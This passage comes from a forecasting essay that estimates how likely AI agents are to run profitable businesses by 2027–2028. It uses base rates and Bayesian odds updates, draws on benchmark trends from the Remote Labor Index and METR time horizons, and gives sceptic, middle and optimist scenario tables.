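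The modest claim is easier to meet than most claims in its class. Hinton expected software to outdo radiologists and Musk expected a million robotaxis, whereas a profit of $1 would satisfy the modest claim as worded. Doubling the odds to account for this is a judgement. Someone could instead put the claim in the deployment class, whose 40% base rate gives odds of 0.67. Changing the class has the same effect as multiplying odds of 0.2 by about 3.3, so it should replace the adjustment for difficulty, not be combined with it.

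The large claim involves a harder task than any in the reference class. Many people can read scans or drive taxis, but very few could turn $100,000 into $1 million within a year in four attempts out of ten. Multiplying the odds by 0.2 is again a judgement, and a sceptic could defend a much lower multiplier.

### What the losses so far imply

The size of an update depends on how much more likely the evidence is if the claim will come true than if it won't:

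new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the claim will come true ÷ chance of the evidence if it won't)

The main evidence is that by December 2026 no well-documented agent-run business had shown a lasting profit after compute costs. If the modest claim is going to come true, there was perhaps a 45% chance of seeing no such business yet, because AI is improving quickly and few people have run long tests. If the claim is going to fail, the chance was perhaps 90%. Both numbers are judgements, and the ratio between them halves the odds that the claim will come true.

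The same evidence counts more heavily against the large claim. If agents will soon be able to turn $100,000 into $1 million, they would probably be making small profits already. The chance of seeing no such profits was therefore perhaps 18% if the claim is true, again compared with 90% if it is false, so the evidence multiplies the odds of the claim by 0.2.

The 15 losing businesses in Andon Labs' test are closer to one piece of evidence than to 15, because they all ran on one platform over the same 77 hours, and even good new businesses usually lose money over so short a time. It would therefore be wrong to update separately on each loss. Even a mild multiplier of 0.9 for each would reduce the odds by almost 80%.

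Simulations also suggest that running a company is harder for agents than doing tasks. Princeton researchers built CEO-Bench, in which an agent manages a fictional software company for 500 days, starting with $1 million and no customers. The agent sets prices, buys advertising and negotiates with large clients, but has to infer how satisfied customers are from complaints and cancellations. According to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*, most models went bankrupt, and a simple set of rules with no AI did better than nearly all of them. The rules may work better in the simulation than they would in a real market. Still, most of these agents could not preserve their capital, and the large claim requires them to multiply it by ten.

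### Extrapolating the Remote Labor Index

The best reason to raise the probability is that agents are improving quickly at paid work. On the Remote Labor Index, the automation rate rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about 12 months. A percentage can't grow exponentially for long, so forecasters often use a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off near 100%. On this curve, the odds of success grow by the same factor every month.

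A rate of 2.5% is odds of 0.026 and a rate of 41.3% is odds of 0.70, so the odds grew about 27-fold in the year. A rate of 90% is odds of 9, or 12.8 times the latest figure:

12 months × ln(12.8) ÷ ln(27.4) ≈ 9 months

October 2025 to November 2026 is closer to 13 months, so the answer is nine or ten months. If nothing changes, the automation rate will reach 90% around August or September 2027, just before the last start date for the modest claim. The curve also gives about 62% in February 2027 and 79% in May, so anyone can check the curve well before August.

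The extrapolation may be wrong. It uses a curve through two points, which always fits them perfectly, so the fit is no evidence that the curve is right. The same curve gives about 24% for July 2026, but human judges measured 15.8% that month.

The endpoint is also Anthropic's score for its own model. Using only the rise from 2.5% to the 15.8% measured in July would move the 90% date to around the end of 2027, which is too late for the modest claim.

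The agents' setup also changed, partly through a fivefold increase in the highest spending limit. Another fivefold increase would allow $750 per project, more than the average project is worth, so a business couldn't keep improving its results this way.

The curve might also level off well below 100%. The Center for AI Safety found that agents still could not playtest a real-time game, and enough projects like this would keep the rate below 90%. It is very hard to tell from the early part of a logistic curve where it will level off. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, gives this as a reason for not fitting one to its own data. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that small differences in early data can produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

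For contrast, ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) fits a similar curve to far more data. It follows five models on 134 tasks for at least 12 hours each. The average score over time is very close to:

S(t) = S_max ÷ (1 + (t_mid ÷ t)^β)

Here t is the time an agent has worked on the task, S_max is the score at which the agent levels off, t_mid is the time it takes to reach half that score, and β is how sharply the score improves. A curve fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted scores for the rest of the 12 hours to within about one point out of 100, but this worked for averages over many tasks. On single tasks, agents often got stuck for hours, or suddenly improved or got worse. A single business could easily stall or change suddenly in the same way.

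ByteDance Seed also found that the speed at which new models learn from their work doubles about every three months. This is encouraging for a long-running business, but the test gave agents detailed feedback. A shop with 11 visitors can't provide that, and even a faster learner would have to wait for customers to respond.

Even a 90% automation rate would not show that an agent can find customers, because the index supplies every brief.

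### METR's time horizon

Another widely cited trend is METR's time horizon, which measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software, machine learning and computer security, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each AI agent then attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve showing how the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer, and the 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The agent may take much more or much less time than a person does.

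| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

The figures come from Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The horizon's doubling time depends on the period. METR (2026) reports a doubling time of about seven months for 2019 to 2025 and about three months since 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives four months, relaying a report by MIT Technology Review.

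METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable because the best models fail too few of its tasks for it to tell how far their ability extends. For Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR's David Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy". The times humans take on the longest tasks are also uncertain, because METR had measured them for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest.

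The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. However, some doublings are harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

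#### From 12 hours to three months

It is tempting to treat three months of running a business as one long task. Thirteen weeks of 40 hours is 520 hours, about 43 times Opus 4.6's horizon, or 5.4 doublings. Counting from February 2026:

| Doubling time | Horizon reaches 520 hours |
|---|---|
| 3 months | June 2027 |
| 4 months | Late 2027 |
| 7 months | April 2029 |

With a four-month doubling time, the uncertainty about Opus 4.6 alone moves the date anywhere from early 2027 to spring 2028.

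Even a precise date would be little help in predicting profit. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Much of a shop's work is like this, since replying to one customer hardly depends on replying to the last, so an agent with a short horizon might handle the daily work. Deciding to abandon a bad product after two months depends on everything that happened before, but it also requires knowledge that METR's tasks don't test.

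METR's tasks also lack much of what makes business difficult. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences that METR acknowledges. A computer can score the tasks, no other agents compete or cooperate, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes seldom have lasting consequences. An online shop has rivals, a limited budget and customers who may never return after a bad order.

A long horizon would be good evidence that an agent can build a website, connect it to a payment system and repair it when it breaks, but weak evidence that the agent can choose something people want to buy. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that in one of them, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Choosing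 a product requires similar judgement, and the results of the choice come slowly.

### How much to adjust for the trend

Agents also do worse on real work than on tests. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside two AI companies to estimate the longest tasks that agents can complete 80% of the time. It estimates about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google, whereas extrapolations from METR's chart give lengths 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap arises because task length is measured by how long a person takes, and an employee who knows the project can be up to ten times as fast as the outsiders METR hires, but adjusting for a tenfold difference still leaves a three- or fourfold gap.

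AI agents are nevertheless getting better at real work quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October, agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If the odds of success kept growing at those rates, they would rise six- to ninefold in a year, which is much slower than the 27-fold rise on the Remote Labor Index. These agents also have large budgets. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at public prices, which hardly any small online business could afford.

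AI may also be speeding up its own development. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that its models' benchmark scores had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, mostly because of help from AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the researchers saw no significant bottlenecks ahead. But Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Naam cites two economists who find that increases in spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

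If the acceleration is real, it has already contributed to Fable 5.2's score of 41.3%, so extrapolating from that score and then doubling the speed counts the same acceleration twice. The base rate also includes some progress, since cars and image recognition were improving when Musk and Hinton made their forecasts. The trend multiplier should therefore reflect only how much faster AI is improving now, and how much that helps with customers and competition. For the modest claim, a multiplier of 2.5 is a reasonable judgement.

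### The modest claim

| Step | Sceptic | Middle | Optimist | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Base rate |
| Difficulty compared with the class | × 1 | × 2 | × 4 | Judgement |
| Evidence so far | × 0.3 | × 0.5 | × 0.8 | Judgement |
| Trend | × 1.5 | × 2.5 | × 4 | Judgement |
| Odds if somebody makes the ten runs | 0.09 | 0.5 | 2.56 | Calculated |
| The same as a probability | 8% | 33% | 72% | Calculated |
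| Chance that somebody makes and publishes the runs in time | 50% | 70% | 90% | Judgement |
| **Estimate** | **4%** | **23%** | **65%** | Calculated |

The sceptic uses a low trend multiplier because of Naam's figures and because better work doesn't bring in customers. The optimist can point out that the claim requires only a tiny profit, that the agent may choose the easiest business, and that Fable 5.2 would nearly have broken even, before compute costs, with an ordinary conversion rate.

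Somebody is fairly likely to make the runs because they are affordable. If the model costs $130 a day, as it did at Luna's shop, ten runs of 90 days would cost about $117,000 in compute. Each business would have to earn $11,700 before compute costs to break even, so a profitable agent would probably have to work in short sessions or use a cheaper model.

The range from 4% to 65% is wide partly because each end uses only the sceptic's inputs or only the optimist's. Someone who accepts the sceptic's view of customers but the optimist's view of the trend would get a probability nearer the middle. About one in four is a fair summary, and anyone nearly certain either way should be able to name the input that justifies it.

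### The large claim

| Step | Sceptic | Middle | Optimist | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting odds | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | Base rate |
| Difficulty compared with the class | × 0.05 | × 0.2 | × 0.5 | Judgement |
| Evidence so far | × 0.1 | × 0.2 | × 0.4 | Judgement |
| Trend | × 1.5 | × 3 | × 8 | Judgement |
| Odds if somebody makes the ten runs | 0.0015 | 0.024 | 0.32 | Calculated |
| The same as a probability | 0.15% | 2.3% | 24% | Calculated |
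| Chance that somebody makes and publishes the runs in time | 30% | 50% | 70% | Judgement |
| **Estimate** | **0.05%** | **1%** | **17%** | Calculated |

The sceptic's 0.05% is too precise to take literally, because the chance that the whole method is wrong is larger than that. For example, the old forecasts could be a poor guide to AI in 2028. It would be more honest to say "below 1%".

The optimist's high trend multiplier allows for a dramatic speedup in AI development. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead writer of AI 2027, wrote in November that "the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all", according to Mother Jones. Most people who worry about such an event expect it later. If he is right, agents in 2028 could be far better at business than any current trend suggests, though their competitors would be better too.

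The organisers would have to leave the agents alone with $1 million for a year, even if most were losing money. A company whose agent could reliably multiply money by ten would also have good reason to use it quietly instead of publishing the results.

A useful check is the Metaculus forecast from October 2025, when users gave a 13% chance that an AI would pass Suleyman's test once by the end of 2029. The large claim requires four successes without human help, and its deadline is a year earlier, although it doesn't restrict the agent to online retail. An estimate well below 13% therefore makes sense. The optimist's 17% implies that the Metaculus estimate was much too low, which is possible because that estimate predates the models of 2026.

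### What would change the estimates

The first credible profit would matter a great deal. Suppose that, if the modest claim is going to come true, there is a 70% chance that an independently checked agent business will show three months of profit after compute by the end of June 2027, and otherwise a 15% chance. These are judgements too. If such a business appears, the middle odds become:

0.5 × (0.70 ÷ 0.15) ≈ 2.3, or 70%

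If none appears, they become:

0.5 × (0.30 ÷ 0.85) ≈ 0.18, or 15%

Both percentages still need multiplying by the chance that somebody makes the ten runs.

A small profit would raise the probability of the large claim much less, because that claim depends on whether an agent can spend $100,000 as productively as $1,000. An agent doubling $50,000 in three months by selling to ordinary customers would be much stronger evidence. If this result is 20 times as likely when the large claim is going to come true as when it isn't, the middle odds rise from 0.024 to 0.48, which is a probability of 32%. But if nobody has started the runs by the end of December 2027, the claim will fail regardless of what agents can do by then.

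A new score on the Remote Labor Index should move the estimates only a little, since the index leaves out customers. The trend multiplier for the modest claim should go up if human judges confirm a rate above 60% in early 2027, and down if they find that Fable 5.2 should have scored 20% instead of 41.3%.

### Common errors

- Counting one forecast twice. If three executives predict the same thing because they have seen the same benchmark results, they supply roughly one piece of evidence. Doubling the odds for each of them would multiply the odds by eight instead of two. Suleyman's forecasts of 2023 and 2025 aren't independent of each other either.
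- Treating revenue as profit. A headline about Fable 5.2's $698 in sales would have made a failed experiment look like a success.
- Ignoring unpublished failures. If 100 people each run an agent that has a 5% chance of making a profit, about five will succeed, and theirs may be the only accounts that anyone reads.
- Reading an expired deadline as proof of impossibility. OpenAI reached a $500 billion valuation only four months after the date in AI 2027. When Suleyman's two-year deadline passed, it showed that his date was wrong, and it lowered the odds for his next date somewhat. It did not show that an agent will never pass his test.
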